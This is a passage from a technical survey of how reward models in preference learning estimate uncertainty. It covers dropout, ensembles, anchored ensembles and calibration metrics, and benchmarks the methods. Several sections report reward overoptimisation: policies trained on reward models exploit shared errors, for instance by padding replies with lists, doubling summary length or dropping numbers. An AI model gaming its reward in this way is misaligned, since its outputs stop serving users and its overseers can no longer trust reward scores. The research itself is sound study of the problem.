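The formula also gives no spread to a feature whose weight is zero. In the two-feature example used for the Bayesian last layer, the fitted weights were $(1.06, 0)$, because no comparison had tested the second feature. Dropout at a rate of 0.5 gives a standard deviation of 1.06 both for a new pair that differs by $(1,0)$ and for one that differs by $(1,3)$. The Laplace approximation gave 0.63 for the first pair and 3.07 for the second.

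Where the weights aren't zero, the spread grows with the size of the features, so it depends on the type of unit. Gal and Ghahramani trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide and used them to extrapolate. They plotted a band of two standard deviations for a network of rectified linear units, whose outputs can grow without limit, but plotted eight for a network of tanh units, whose outputs stay between −1 and 1, to make the band visible.

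A spread that doesn't shrink as labels accumulate causes particular trouble when choosing comparisons, because an acquisition function may keep selecting pairs that existing labels already cover well. Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer argue more broadly in *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that many popular uncertainty methods are poorly suited to sequential decisions.

### Gaps in the derivation

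Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani (2018) raised separate objections to the mathematics of the variational argument in *Variational Bayesian dropout*. Dropout's $q$ puts all its probability on a finite set of weight matrices, one for each mask. A Gaussian prior gives any finite set a probability of zero, so the KL divergence between $q$ and the prior is undefined.

Earlier work had proposed two repairs, either adding a little noise to $q$ or rounding both distributions to a grid. Hron and colleagues proved that both lead to the same objective in the limit, after subtracting a constant that grows to infinity, so the same training procedure can still be used. But the repaired objective is no longer a lower bound on the marginal likelihood, so it may be unreliable for choosing the prior. Hron and colleagues suggest that this is why engineers have had to tune the prior on held-out data.

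Hron and colleagues found a worse problem in Gaussian dropout, which multiplies weights or units by random numbers centred on 1. *Variational Dropout and the Local Reparameterization Trick* (2015) had recast it as variational inference with a prior density proportional to $1/|w|$, which has infinite total probability. They showed that the posterior's total can be infinite too, using logistic regression with a single observation, which is mathematically the same as one Bradley–Terry comparison on one feature. Cutting off the prior at extreme values doesn't help, because the posterior mean can then approach zero, any positive number or infinity, depending on how the cut-offs move outwards. They conclude that the method may still predict well, but as penalised maximum likelihood rather than Bayesian inference.

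### Tuning or learning the rate

One reply is to tune the dropout rate to the data. *RewardUQ* included the rate in its hyperparameter search on held-out comparisons. Tuning can make the error bars about right on average for one dataset, but someone who collects labels in rounds would need to keep retuning. In the example with a variance of 5, the rate would have to fall from 0.5 to about 0.001 to reduce the variance a thousandfold. The rate also controls how strongly dropout regularises the network, as Gillis and Trappenberg point out. For given weights, changing a common rate multiplies every variance by the same factor, so it cannot widen the error bars for unfamiliar items relative to familiar ones.

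Another reply is to learn the dropout rate along with the weights, which *Counterfactual Prediction with Deep Instrumental Variables Networks* mentions as an option. The spread can then shrink, but with on-or-off masks it may shrink too fast. In the one-feature example, a mask that removes the feature lowers the log-likelihood by 0.316 nats per comparison. If we ignore the prior, optimizing the variational objective sets the odds of dropping the feature to $e^{-0.316n}$ after $n$ comparisons. The dropout rate is therefore 4% after ten comparisons and about $2 \times 10^{-14}$ after a hundred, when the true posterior still has a standard deviation of about 0.3.

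Learned Gaussian noise avoids this collapse because its width can shrink gradually. If each weight has its own noise level and the prior is an ordinary Gaussian, the method is variational inference with a diagonal covariance, as in the simpler form of the variational last layer.

### Dropout as a cheap ensemble

Another defence treats Monte Carlo dropout as an ensemble, without claiming that it gives a posterior. Each dropout mask defines a smaller network, so training with dropout amounts to training an ensemble whose members share weights. With 64 features, the last layer alone has $2^{64}$ possible masks. The members' disagreement could be useful even if its scale were arbitrary, because an acquisition function only has to rank the unlabelled pairs.

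The networks that dropout samples differ less than separately trained networks do. Gillis and Trappenberg note that they are highly correlated and all lie around one trained solution, so dropout tends to underestimate epistemic uncertainty, particularly far from the training data. If dropout is only an ensemble, its value depends on how well it performs, and the evidence from control tasks is not encouraging. Dropout gave do-nothing policies high lower bounds in three of five Atari games. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023) found that choosing comparisons by disagreement within an ordinary ensemble worked better than choosing them with dropout.

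### Dropout on implicit rewards

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses the Bradley–Terry loss with an implicit reward,

$$r(x,y) = \lambda \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \lambda \log Z(x)$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before preference training, and $\lambda$ sets the scale of the reward. The term with $Z(x)$ is the same for all replies to a prompt, so it cancels when they are compared. If training doubles the probability of one reply and leaves another's unchanged, the first reply's reward is $0.69\lambda$ higher than the second's.

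In *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration*, Mehta, Belakaria and colleagues (2023) estimate the uncertainty of the implicit reward by adding a dropout layer near the end of the model. They wanted the uncertainty of the model that writes the replies, and they chose dropout because running other methods in parallel would take much more memory. *RewardUQ* places the dropout directly before the layer that predicts the next token and uses the same mask for both replies in a training pair. To score a reply, it computes the implicit reward under several masks and takes the mean and standard deviation.

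One version of the method in Mehta and colleagues works token by token instead. It finds the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of each token's log-probability across masks, then adds them up:

$$\text{bounds on } r = \sum_i (\mu_i \pm \beta \sigma_i) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

Adding the standard deviations assumes that the errors on all the tokens have the same sign. For 100 tokens with standard deviations of 0.1, the sum is 10, whereas independent errors would give 1. Scoring the whole reply under each mask would measure the correct value, which can be anything from 0 to 10. The token-by-token bounds are never narrower than bounds based on that value, but they can make long replies look too uncertain. The printed formula for $\sigma_i$ also fails to subtract the mean, presumably by mistake. If five masks all gave a log-probability of −3, it would return 3.35 instead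 of zero.

Dropout poses another problem in a DPO model because the masks change $\pi$ but not $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The implicit reward therefore varies from mask to mask even before the model trains on any comparisons. Some of this variation is in next-word predictions the model learned from ordinary text, and more comparisons won't necessarily reduce it.

### What it costs

Dropout's main attraction is that it takes little computation, especially when it covers only the last layer of a reward model. Masking a linear head produces another weight vector, so if the 64 summed features of an Atari trajectory are already stored, scoring it under 50 masks takes 3,200 multiplications. Dropout throughout the network needs a full pass for each mask. Gal and Ghahramani point out that these passes can run in parallel, which saves time but not computation. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, last-layer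 dropout clearly improves on a single prediction but recovers only part of the benefit of dropout throughout the network.

| Method | Extra training | Extra work per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout on a reward model's last layer | None | One dot product per mask |
| Dropout throughout the network | None | One full pass per mask |
| Bayesian last layer | One pass over the data to build the matrix | One matrix-vector product |
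| Laplace-LoRA | About 10% more time | Backpropagation through the model |
| Ensemble of five networks | Four more training runs | Four more full passes |

The DPO version takes more computation than last-layer dropout on a reward model because its output layer has one output per vocabulary token. With 4,096 features and a vocabulary of 100,000, each mask adds about 410 million multiplications per token. Fifty masks would take about three times as much computation as running a 7-billion-parameter model once. The method also trains the language model itself and needs the reference model's probabilities. *RewardUQ* therefore tested it only on models with up to 4 billion parameters, although its other experiments used models with up to 32 billion.

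## How do ensembles represent reward uncertainty?

An ensemble consists of several reward models, each of which serves as one candidate reward function. If member $k$ of $K$ gives a reply the reward $r_k$, the ensemble's estimate $\bar r$ and its uncertainty $u$ are

$$\bar r = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k r_k, \qquad u = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (r_k - \bar r)^2}$$

*RewardUQ* divides by $K-1$ instead of $K$, which makes the spread 12% larger for five members. With either divisor, a small ensemble gives only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If five members were independent draws from a Gaussian, their spread would typically differ from the true standard deviation by about a third.

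An optimiser can maximise the mean of the ensemble members' scores, the lowest score, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Suppose four members score a reply at 2 and the fifth scores it at 7. The mean is 3, the minimum is 2, and the mean minus half the variance is 1. If all five members score another reply at 2.5, its value is 2.5 under every rule. The first reply therefore ranks higher under the mean, while the second ranks higher under the two conservative rules.

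### Where the differences come from

Ensemble members differ only if something in their training differs. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) started five members from the same language model and varied only the random initial weights of the reward head and the order of the data. Bootstrap resampling also varies the data by training each member on comparisons drawn at random with replacement, which leaves out about 37% of them on average. Coste and colleagues instead gave every member all the data, because training on less makes each member worse.

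Ensembles also differ in how much of the network their members share. The members can be separate heads on a language model shared up to its last layer, separate adapters on the same frozen weights, separate fine-tuning runs from the same starting point, or separate pre-training runs. Each option shares less than the one before and takes more computation. A mistake in a shared part affects every member, so it may not show up as disagreement.

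The evidence is mixed on how much it matters that ensemble members share parameters. Yang and colleagues report a 2024 comparison in which adapter ensembles did about as well as full ones in best-of-n sampling, while last-layer ensembles helped little. But *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) found that three linear heads on one 1.3-billion-parameter model reached about the same true reward in reinforcement learning as three separate reward models.

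### Are the members samples from a posterior?

An ensemble can be interpreted as Bayesian because it averages over many plausible weight settings, as the posterior predictive does. Separate training runs can also reach quite different solutions, and Gillis and Trappenberg credit this variety for the strong uncertainty estimates of full-network ensembles, which they call the gold standard. However, ordinary training does nothing to make solutions appear in the ensemble in proportion to their posterior probabilities.

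An ensemble of linear heads on frozen features can understate reward uncertainty. With weight decay, the training loss has a single minimum, so all the heads end at the same weights if training runs to completion. Their predicted rewards then have zero spread, even after only eight comparisons.

A change to the training fixes this for linear regression with Gaussian noise. Suppose the targets are $y_i = w^\top x_i$ plus noise of variance $s^2$, and the prior on $w$ is a Gaussian with mean zero and precision $\lambda$. To train one member:

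1. Draw a random start $w_0$ from the prior.
2. Add fresh Gaussian noise of variance $s^2$ to every target, giving $\tilde y_i$.
3. Minimise the squared error while pulling the weights towards $w_0$ instead of towards zero:

$$\frac{1}{2s^2}\sum_i (\tilde y_i - w^\top x_i)^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w - w_0\rVert^2$$

The solution is

$$w = H^{-1}\Big(\frac{1}{s^2}\sum_i \tilde y_i x_i + \lambda w_0\Big), \qquad H = \lambda I + \frac{1}{s^2}\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$$

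The average of $w$ across members is the posterior mean. Inside the brackets, the added noise has covariance $\frac{1}{s^2}\sum_i x_i x_i^\top$ and the random starts have covariance $\lambda I$. These add up to $H$, so the covariance of $w$ is $H^{-1} H H^{-1} = H^{-1}$, which is the posterior covariance. Each member is therefore an exact posterior sample.

Comparisons are yes-or-no labels, so we cannot add Gaussian noise to them. Bootstrap resampling is a natural substitute, but it gives only an approximation. The table uses the earlier example with two features and eight comparisons. The first item won seven of the comparisons, and the items never differed in the second feature.

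| How the members differ | Standard deviation of first weight | Standard deviation of second weight |
|---|---|---|
| Random starts, ordinary weight decay | 0 | 0 |
| Bootstrap resampling, ordinary weight decay | 0.36 | 0 |
| Pull towards own random start | 0.41 | 1 |
| Pull towards own random start, with resampling | 0.56 | 1 |
| Exact posterior | 0.64 | 1 |

Resampling alone gives no uncertainty about the untested feature. Pulling each ensemble member's weights towards their random starting values gives exactly the right uncertainty about that feature, because the data don't move its weight, but too little uncertainty about the tested feature's weight. *RewardUQ* uses this pull to keep its small heads diverse and includes no resampling in its training objective. The ensemble's spread matches the prior only if the starting values have the variance implied by the strength of the pull. If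 that strength is tuned on held-out data, as in *RewardUQ*, the variance no longer matches it unless the scale of the starting values changes accordingly.

In a deep network, the result no longer holds exactly, even with Gaussian noise. The derivation requires a loss with one minimum and a solution that depends linearly on the noise and the initialization. A deep network's loss has many minima, and each ensemble member ends in one that training can reach from its initialization. The posterior instead weights each region of parameter space by its total probability. Under a flat prior, if two regions fit the data equally well but one has nine times the volume, the posterior gives them 90% and 10%, while training might reach each half the time. Gillis and Trappenberg accordingly list this "anchored" kind of ensemble as approximately Bayesian.

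### Why the rewards need centring

Ensemble members can assign different rewards to the same reply and still make the same prediction for every comparison, because under the Bradley–Terry model, adding a constant to all of a member's rewards for a prompt doesn't change its predictions. In the table, for example, adding 5 to the second member's rewards changes none of its predictions.

| Reply | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 2 plus 5 |
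|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 3.5 | 8.5 |
| B | 2.5 | 2.0 | 7.0 |

Without the constant, both replies have a spread of 0.25. Adding the constant to member 2's scores raises the spread to 2.75 for A and 2.25 for B, and nearly all of that is false disagreement. The constant can also reverse the ranking, although both members prefer A. When half the variance is subtracted from the mean, A scores 3.22 and B scores 2.22 before the shift, but A scores 1.97 and B scores 2.22 after it. Taking the minimum after the shift would return member 1's score every time.

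The usual remedy, which comes from *Helping or Herding?* and is also used in *RewardUQ*, is to penalise the sum of the two rewards in each training pair. This centres the rewards around zero on the training pairs, but the members' constants may still differ on unfamiliar prompts. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows that standardising each member's scores over a whole dataset can also leave a separate constant for each prompt, which inflates the disagreement between members. Subtracting each member's average over several replies to the same prompt would remove the constant exactly.

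### One backbone and a hundred heads

An epistemic neural network represents an ensemble as a single model with an extra input, an index $z$ that selects one candidate reward function. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, built one on Google DeepMind's 9-billion-parameter Gemma model to help choose comparisons. The shared backbone turns a prompt and reply into an embedding $\phi$. Index 0 sends it to a main head, which gives the ordinary reward estimate. Each index from 1 to 100 selects a pair of small networks and adds their outputs:

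$$r(x,y,z) = f_z(\phi) + g_z(\phi)$$

The weights of $f_z$ are random and never change, while training adjusts $g_z$ so that the sum fits the comparisons. Where there are data, $g_z$ compensates for the random output of $f_z$. Elsewhere that output remains, and it varies with the index. These fixed networks are the randomised prior functions that Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer studied in 2018. If both networks were linear and $g_z$ had weight decay, the decay would pull each member towards its own random start.

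Asghari and colleagues trained all 100 ensemble members on the same choices. By the linear calculation above, the members' spread is probably too narrow where data are plentiful.

The extra networks add less than 5% to the model's parameters, whereas 100 separate copies would need 900 billion parameters. A program can run the backbone once per reply and reuse its output for every index. As with a dropout mask, the index has to stay the same for both replies in a comparison, so that any constant one member adds to both rewards cancels.

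The main weakness is that the heads share a backbone, which only the main head's training updates. As with a Bayesian last layer, the ensemble's spread cannot reflect anything the embedding leaves out. Asghari and colleagues suggest modelling uncertainty deeper in the network as future work.

### Errors that every member shares

Afrin and Shihab divide each member's error into a part $c$ that all members share and an independent part $e_k$. Then

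$$\text{Var}(\text{error of the mean}) = \text{Var}(c) + \frac{\text{Var}(e_k)}{K}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[u^2] = \frac{K-1}{K}\,\text{Var}(e_k)$$

Averaging the ensemble members does not reduce the error they share, and the spread of their predictions does not include it. If shared error accounts for 0.6 of a total variance of 1, averaging five members reduces the error variance to 0.68, about as much as averaging 1.5 independent members would. Averaging 100 members reduces it only to 0.604.

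The members' scores alone cannot reveal a shared error. If all five members give lists an extra point, lists may be a point better or all five may overrate them, and the scores would be the same in both cases. Detecting the error takes an outside measure of quality, but noise in that measure looks like an error that all the members share. Afrin and Shihab show that comparing the members with two outside measures whose errors are independent removes this effect. They also cite Gleave and Irving's finding that ensemble spread is only weakly related to error in fine-tuned reward models.

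### Do ensembles reduce overoptimisation?

Coste and colleagues tested ensembles in the best-of-n setup that Yang and colleagues later used for Laplace-LoRA, with the same gold model and policy size. The main reward models had 44 million parameters. In one version, Coste and colleagues flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

Ensembles improved the final gold score by about 30% over the average single reward model with clean labels, and by up to about 75% with noisy labels. With noisy labels, maximising the ensemble's mean reward still led to overoptimisation, but maximising the minimum, or the mean minus half the variance, prevented it. Four members did about as well as five in most cases, as the formula for shared errors would suggest.

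In reinforcement learning, the conservative rules reduced overoptimisation but did not eliminate it on their own. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the starting policy eliminated it without a notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which lowered the gold score significantly. When the policy maximised the mean under noisy labels, the variance between ensemble members grew about 2.5-fold during training. With a variance penalty, it grew by only about 20%. This suggests that the policy trained on the mean was exploiting the errors of individual members.

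### Five pre-training runs

*Helping or Herding?* used human preference labels for its main tests and reached a less favourable conclusion. The experimenters used different random seeds to pre-train five T5 language models at each of three sizes. They fine-tuned each model five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for every task and size. On familiar data, the 25 were almost equally accurate. But on new summaries, two of the largest models from different pre-training runs picked the same summary as the best of 16 only 40% of the time, compared with 57% for two from the same run.

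The table gives win rates for best-of-64 sampling when summarising Reddit posts. A win means that a larger reward model scored the selected summary above one from the starting policy. Each ensemble averages the scores of its five members.

| Size of each reward model | Single model | Different fine-tuning seeds | Different pre-training seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
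| 770 million | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| 3 billion | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |

At every size, varying the pre-training seed gave at least twice the improvement of varying only the fine-tuning seed. The larger reward model used for evaluation learned from the same preference data as the ensemble members, so it may share some of their errors. A second evaluation therefore used PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen those data. Its results confirmed the advantage of varying pre-training seeds for summaries but showed no significant difference between the two kinds of ensemble for a helpful assistant.

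Reinforcement learning produced overoptimisation even in ensembles with different pre-training seeds. With the smallest reward models, cutting the penalty for moving away from the starting policy (from 0.1 to 0.01) lowered the larger model's average score for the summaries from −0.37 to −0.82 for ensembles with different pre-training seeds, from −0.39 to −1.31 for ensembles with different fine-tuning seeds, and from −0.40 to −1.78 for a single model.

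The experimenters then looked for errors that all the members shared. In the preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected assistant replies contained lists. After reinforcement learning on the ensemble's mean reward, about half of the assistant's replies did. Summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original post, although annotators had only slightly preferred longer summaries. When the reward measured factual consistency instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers. Every member rewarded these changes, so a penalty on their disagreement would have done little to stop them.

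### Making adapters differ

Pre-training several language models is expensive, so Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, tried to force diversity into five adapters on one model. Each adapter has a matrix $A_k$ that selects which directions of a layer's input it responds to. They stacked the five matrices into one matrix $A$ and added a term to the training objective that favours a high value of

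$$\frac{\lVert A\rVert_*}{\lVert A\rVert_F}$$

The numerator, the nuclear norm, is the sum of the stacked matrix's singular values, and the denominator is the square root of the sum of their squares. If two adapters each respond to a single direction with equal strength, the ratio is 1 when the directions are identical and 1.41 when they are perpendicular.

A 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 reward model predicted human preferences for helpful replies with 68.5% accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning, 71.0% with an adapter ensemble and 72.0% when the diversity term was added. The term did not change accuracy on summaries, where the model was much smaller. Policies trained on the diverse ensemble's mean reward still overoptimised it. In Zhai and colleagues' summarisation test, which used four random seeds, subtracting a multiple of the ensemble's spread from the mean eliminated this overoptimisation.

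This ensemble is further from a posterior than most because Zhai and colleagues fitted the average of the five rewards to the labels, rather than fitting each member separately. For example, if two members have margins of +5 and −1 on a pair, their average of +2 fits a label for the first item well, even though the second member ranks the pair incorrectly. A member therefore need not be a plausible reward function on its own, and the spread partly reflects the strength of the diversity term that pushes the members apart.

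### Members from different companies

An ensemble of models from different developers should be more varied than one whose members differ only in random seed. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used four language models, from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families, to evaluate a model learning to solve mathematics problems. The reward was the average log-probability the evaluators assigned to "Yes" when judging a solution. It was smoother than the reward from a single evaluator, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose at first. With longer training, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. One of the four evaluators was the model in training, and the reward included no penalty for disagreement, so a more conservative rule might have done better.

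## How can reward uncertainty be tested, and how do the methods score?

A reward model gives each preference label a probability, and over many comparisons we can check whether these probabilities match the observed frequencies. We can't directly check an error bar on a reward, such as 3.1 ± 0.4, because we can't observe the true reward of a reply. Testing this uncertainty takes more information, such as repeated labels for the same pair, numerical ratings, or a simulated annotator whose reward function the experimenters know.

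### Calibration of predicted preferences

A reward model is calibrated if the replies to which it gives an 80% chance of winning do win 80% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. To measure this, a program sorts the predictions into bins, such as 0.7 to 0.8, and computes the expected calibration error (ECE):

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{freq}(B_m) - \text{pred}(B_m)\big|$$

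Here $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, and $n$ is the total number of predictions. $\text{pred}(B_m)$ is the average predicted probability in the bin, and $\text{freq}(B_m)$ is the share of the bin's replies that won.

A calibration test has to score each comparison in both orders. Suppose a reward model gives one reply in each of 100 pairs a probability of 0.8, and that reply wins 80 times, so the model is perfectly calibrated. Preference datasets often store the preferred reply first. Scoring only the stored order gives 80 predictions of 0.8 and 20 of 0.2, all for replies that won. The expected calibration error (ECE) is then 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.32. Scoring each pair in reverse as well adds the 20 replies that lost despite a prediction of 0.8. The 0.8 bin then has 80 winners out of 100, the 0.2 bin has 20 out of 100, and the ECE is zero. *RewardUQ* scores both orders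 for this reason.

A model can have a low ECE without making useful predictions. A model that ignores its input and always answers 0.5 has an ECE of exactly zero on any set of comparisons scored in both orders. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025), a study of reward models that score steps of reasoning, warns more generally that binned measures favour a predictor that always returns the average. The Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), is a useful complement. It is 0.25 for the model that always answers 0.5 and 0.16 for the calibrated model above. Lower is better, but noisy labels keep even a perfect model above zero.

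Errors in opposite directions can also cancel within a bin. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which forecasts of a 30% chance of rain cover two kinds of day. It rains on 20% of one kind and 40% of the other, so the forecasts look perfectly calibrated on average but are wrong for both. A reward model could likewise be too confident about poems and not confident enough about code.

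Thies and colleagues also measured the calibration of reward models on RewardBench 2, a benchmark in which a reward model has to pick the best of four replies. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. This relationship was strongest for safety and spotting off-topic replies, and weakest for mathematics and following precise instructions. A model's accuracy ranking is therefore only a rough guide to its calibration.

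### Why calibrated preferences are not enough

A prediction of 0.5 can reflect either disagreement among annotators or a lack of data, and checking its calibration cannot show which. *Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the two by evaluating joint predictions, the probabilities a model gives to several labels at once. The table uses the earlier example of two equally likely reward functions, which either both give a pair a margin of zero or give it margins of +5 and −5. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the observed labels.

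| | Both margins zero | Margins of +5 and −5 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance that the first item wins | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Predicted chance that two labels agree | 0.5 | 0.987 |
| Loss on one label | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Average loss on two labels, if annotators always agree | 1.39 | 0.71 |
| Average loss on two labels, if annotators split at random | 1.39 | 2.86 |

Distinguishing the two models requires at least two labels for the same pair. The model with epistemic uncertainty has the lower loss if annotators agree with each other and the higher loss if they split at random.

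Osband and colleagues proved that this difference matters for decisions. A model with a small loss on single labels can still lead to choices no better than random guessing, whereas a small enough joint loss guarantees nearly optimal choices. Labels for unrelated inputs provide little information about joint predictions unless the test includes a great many of them at once, so the researchers built each test from repeats of just two inputs.

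Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, applied this test to language reward models. They trained an ordinary reward model and an ensemble of ten small heads on 40,000 comparisons each, using a larger reward model in place of annotators. The two had similar losses on single labels, but the ensemble had a much lower joint loss, which shows that its disagreement was informative. However, the ordinary model was a weak baseline because it expresses no epistemic uncertainty. The test also didn't include a Bayesian last layer or dropout.

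### Does higher uncertainty go with larger errors?

Another test ranks the comparisons by the model's uncertainty and again by its error, then computes the correlation between the two rankings. This rank correlation is 1 if the orders match and about 0 if they are unrelated. It ignores the scale of the uncertainty estimates, so it suits methods whose estimates have no natural unit. But measuring the error requires the true preference probability, which usually means using a simulated annotator. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) used one and found a correlation of at most 0.36 for ensembles whose average predictions were well calibrated.

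Even a perfect posterior would not reach a rank correlation of 1, because an error bar gives the typical size of an error and actual errors vary around it. Suppose a model's errors are Gaussian, its error bars are exactly right, and half of them are twice as wide as the rest. If we pick one comparison from each half, the one with the wider error bar has the larger error only 70% of the time. The rank correlation across all comparisons is 0.35. A low correlation can therefore mean that the error bars are uninformative or that the true uncertainty hardly varies between comparisons.

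### Scoring the bounds

*RewardUQ* tests upper and lower bounds on the preference probability because they can be evaluated with ordinary labels. It builds the bounds from a separate interval around each reply's reward. This ignores the covariance between the two rewards, so the bounds can be too wide.

The bounds are calibrated if the observed frequencies stay within them. After sorting the comparisons into bins by their upper bounds, the expected bound calibration error (EBCE) counts only the violations:

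$$\text{EBCE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\max\big(\text{freq}(B_m) - \overline p(B_m),\ 0\big)$$

where $\overline p(B_m)$ is the average upper bound in the bin. Since each comparison counts in both orders, the lower bounds give the same number.

A low EBCE does not show that the error bars have the right width, although a high one does show that something is wrong. If the intervals are so wide that every upper bound is close to 1, violations are almost impossible. Intervals of zero width can also give a low EBCE. Their bounds equal the predictions, and the EBCE is then exactly half the ECE because every underestimate in one bin has a matching overestimate in the mirror-image bin. A well-calibrated reward model with no error bars would therefore have an EBCE near zero.

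*RewardUQ*'s other measures reward a method for being confident in the right places. A prediction counts as confident if the two replies' intervals don't overlap, and as true if the preferred reply has the higher reward. Suppose 100 comparisons divide as follows:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 40 | 5 |
| Unconfident | 30 | 25 |

The confident-true rate is 40% and the confident-false rate is 5%. A ranking score combines them:

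$$\text{RS}_\alpha = \frac{CT}{T + \alpha F} - \frac{CF}{F + \alpha T}$$

$CT$ and $CF$ are the numbers of confident true and confident false predictions, and $T$ and $F$ are the total numbers of true and false predictions, here 70 and 30. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the value *RewardUQ* uses, the score is 40/76 − 5/44, or 0.41.

$\alpha$ sets the balance between accuracy and well-placed confidence. The next table compares the example with a model that makes the same predictions but has no error bars, so it is always confident.

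| | $\alpha = 0$ | $\alpha = 0.2$ | $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Same predictions, no error bars | 0 | 0.24 | 0.40 |

The value $\alpha = 0.2$ is a compromise. At $\alpha = 1$, discarding the error bars would improve the score. At $\alpha = 0$, only the proportions of confident predictions matter, so a model with few correct predictions can score as well as one with many.

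The score also penalises justified confidence when labels are noisy. For example, suppose a model has learned the true reward function exactly, and annotators choose the better reply 75% of the time. The model has no epistemic uncertainty, so all 100 of its predictions are confident, with 75 true and 25 false. Its score is 0.31, below the 0.41 in the worked example, although no model could predict these labels better. The problem is smaller on benchmarks with little label noise.

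### Four methods on one benchmark

In February 2026, *RewardUQ* used these measures to compare four methods under one procedure.

| Method | Source of the uncertainty | Largest base model |
|---|---|---|
| Head ensemble | 20 small networks on frozen features | 32 billion parameters |
| Adapter ensemble | 8 LoRA adapters, each with a linear head | 4 billion |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 20 masks before the output layer of a DPO model | 4 billion |
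| Bayesian linear head | A Gaussian over the last layer, on frozen features | 32 billion |

The base models were general-purpose Qwen 3 models, starting at 0.6 billion parameters, and Skywork versions of Qwen 3 with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, already tuned as reward models. The three training sets were UltraFeedback, with about 62,000 comparisons; a Skywork dataset, with 77,000; and the preference data for the Tulu 3 model, with 273,000. The final test was RewardBench, which gives equal weight to ordinary chat, difficult chat, safety and reasoning.

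The experimenters first tuned settings such as the learning rate and regularisation strength on UltraFeedback. They discarded any setting with an ECE above 0.05 or an EBCE above 0.01, then kept the one with the highest ranking score.

The Bayesian linear head had the highest ranking score in most settings, but it trailed the head ensemble when both were trained on UltraFeedback. The hyperparameters were also chosen on UltraFeedback, so the head ensemble may depend more on tuning. It has two regularisation strengths to set, compared with one for the Bayesian head.

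The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The two methods with frozen features, the Bayesian head and the head ensemble, gained the most from the Skywork models, which improved both accuracy and the confident-true rate. *RewardUQ* concludes that most earlier studies, which used general-purpose models, could have done better with a different starting model.

This result complicates the case for a posterior over the last layer. Millions of earlier comparisons had shaped the Skywork features, so the Bayesian head's good scores may come more from those features than from the Gaussian on top of them.

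Larger models scored higher, but with diminishing returns, which *RewardUQ* attributes to their greater overconfidence. As size increased, the confident-true rate rose faster than the confident-false rate fell. The smallest models mostly predicted probabilities near 0.5 and were slightly overconfident in their other predictions.

The methods differed little in calibration. The ECE was generally below 0.10 and the EBCE below 0.04, although the EBCE rose sharply for the head ensemble on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model. Some of this similarity arises because the procedure had already removed poorly calibrated settings, so the methods may not be equally well calibrated without that filter.

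The ranking also depends on the interval widths, which *RewardUQ* set differently for different methods. Narrower intervals make more predictions confident, both correct and incorrect, so different widths could change the ranking even if the posteriors stayed the same.

*RewardUQ* cites Laplace-LoRA but does not test it, so the study does not show whether a posterior over adapter weights beats one over the last layer. It also does not test dropout throughout the network. The study left out reinforcement learning to separate the quality of the uncertainty estimates from the effects of policy training. A high ranking score might not translate into a better policy.

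### A small test in control

Zhou and Biyik compared a wider range of approximations, but on much smaller networks. They tested an ensemble, dropout, a Laplace approximation, last-layer MCMC and their own method, which tracks a Gaussian over 200 directions in weight space. The calibration test used one simulated walking task and three random seeds. Their method had the lowest ECE and the second-best Brier score, behind an ensemble that had chosen its own comparisons.

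They also report the average log-likelihood of held-out labels after 60 comparisons, where higher is better and always answering 0.5 would score −0.69.

| Number of samples or members | Subspace Gaussian | Ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.22 | −0.52 | −0.77 |
| 100 | −0.26 | −0.31 | −0.72 |

Dropout did worse than a coin toss in both cases, so it was confidently wrong on many pairs. The ensemble improved greatly with more members, though 100 separate networks are practical only when they are this small. All of these measures use averaged predictions for single labels. A posterior scores better if it improves those predictions, but the scores cannot show whether its epistemic uncertainty is right.

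### Predicting ratings

In June 2026, *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* compared predicted rewards with numerical ratings. The ratings measured helpfulness in the HelpSteer dataset, overall quality in UltraFeedback and severity of harm in PKU-SafeRLHF. All the methods started from a Llama 3 model already tuned as a reward model.

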